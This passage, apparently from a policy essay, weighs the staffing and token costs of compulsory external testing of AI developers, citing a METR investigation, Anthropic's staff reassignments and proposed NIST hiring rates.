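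Supporters of compulsory testing reply that staff are scarcer than money, and the figures mostly support this. In METR's investigation, for example, Wijk and colleagues spent a combined total of at most 18 working days on site, which would cost under $30,000 at IFP's rate. The tokens cost more than ten times as much, but OpenAI could supply them at once, while the three independent investigators had to come from outside the company.

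Many of the people who could do this testing work for developers. Anthropic recently moved dozens of technical staff from its main research on capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior research leads. That is more people than the low version of the heavy regime would employ to test all five companies. A public body can't reassign staff in this way. At the rate of hiring that NIST proposes for 2027, the US centre would take about two years to reach 94 posts and more than eight years to reach 309.
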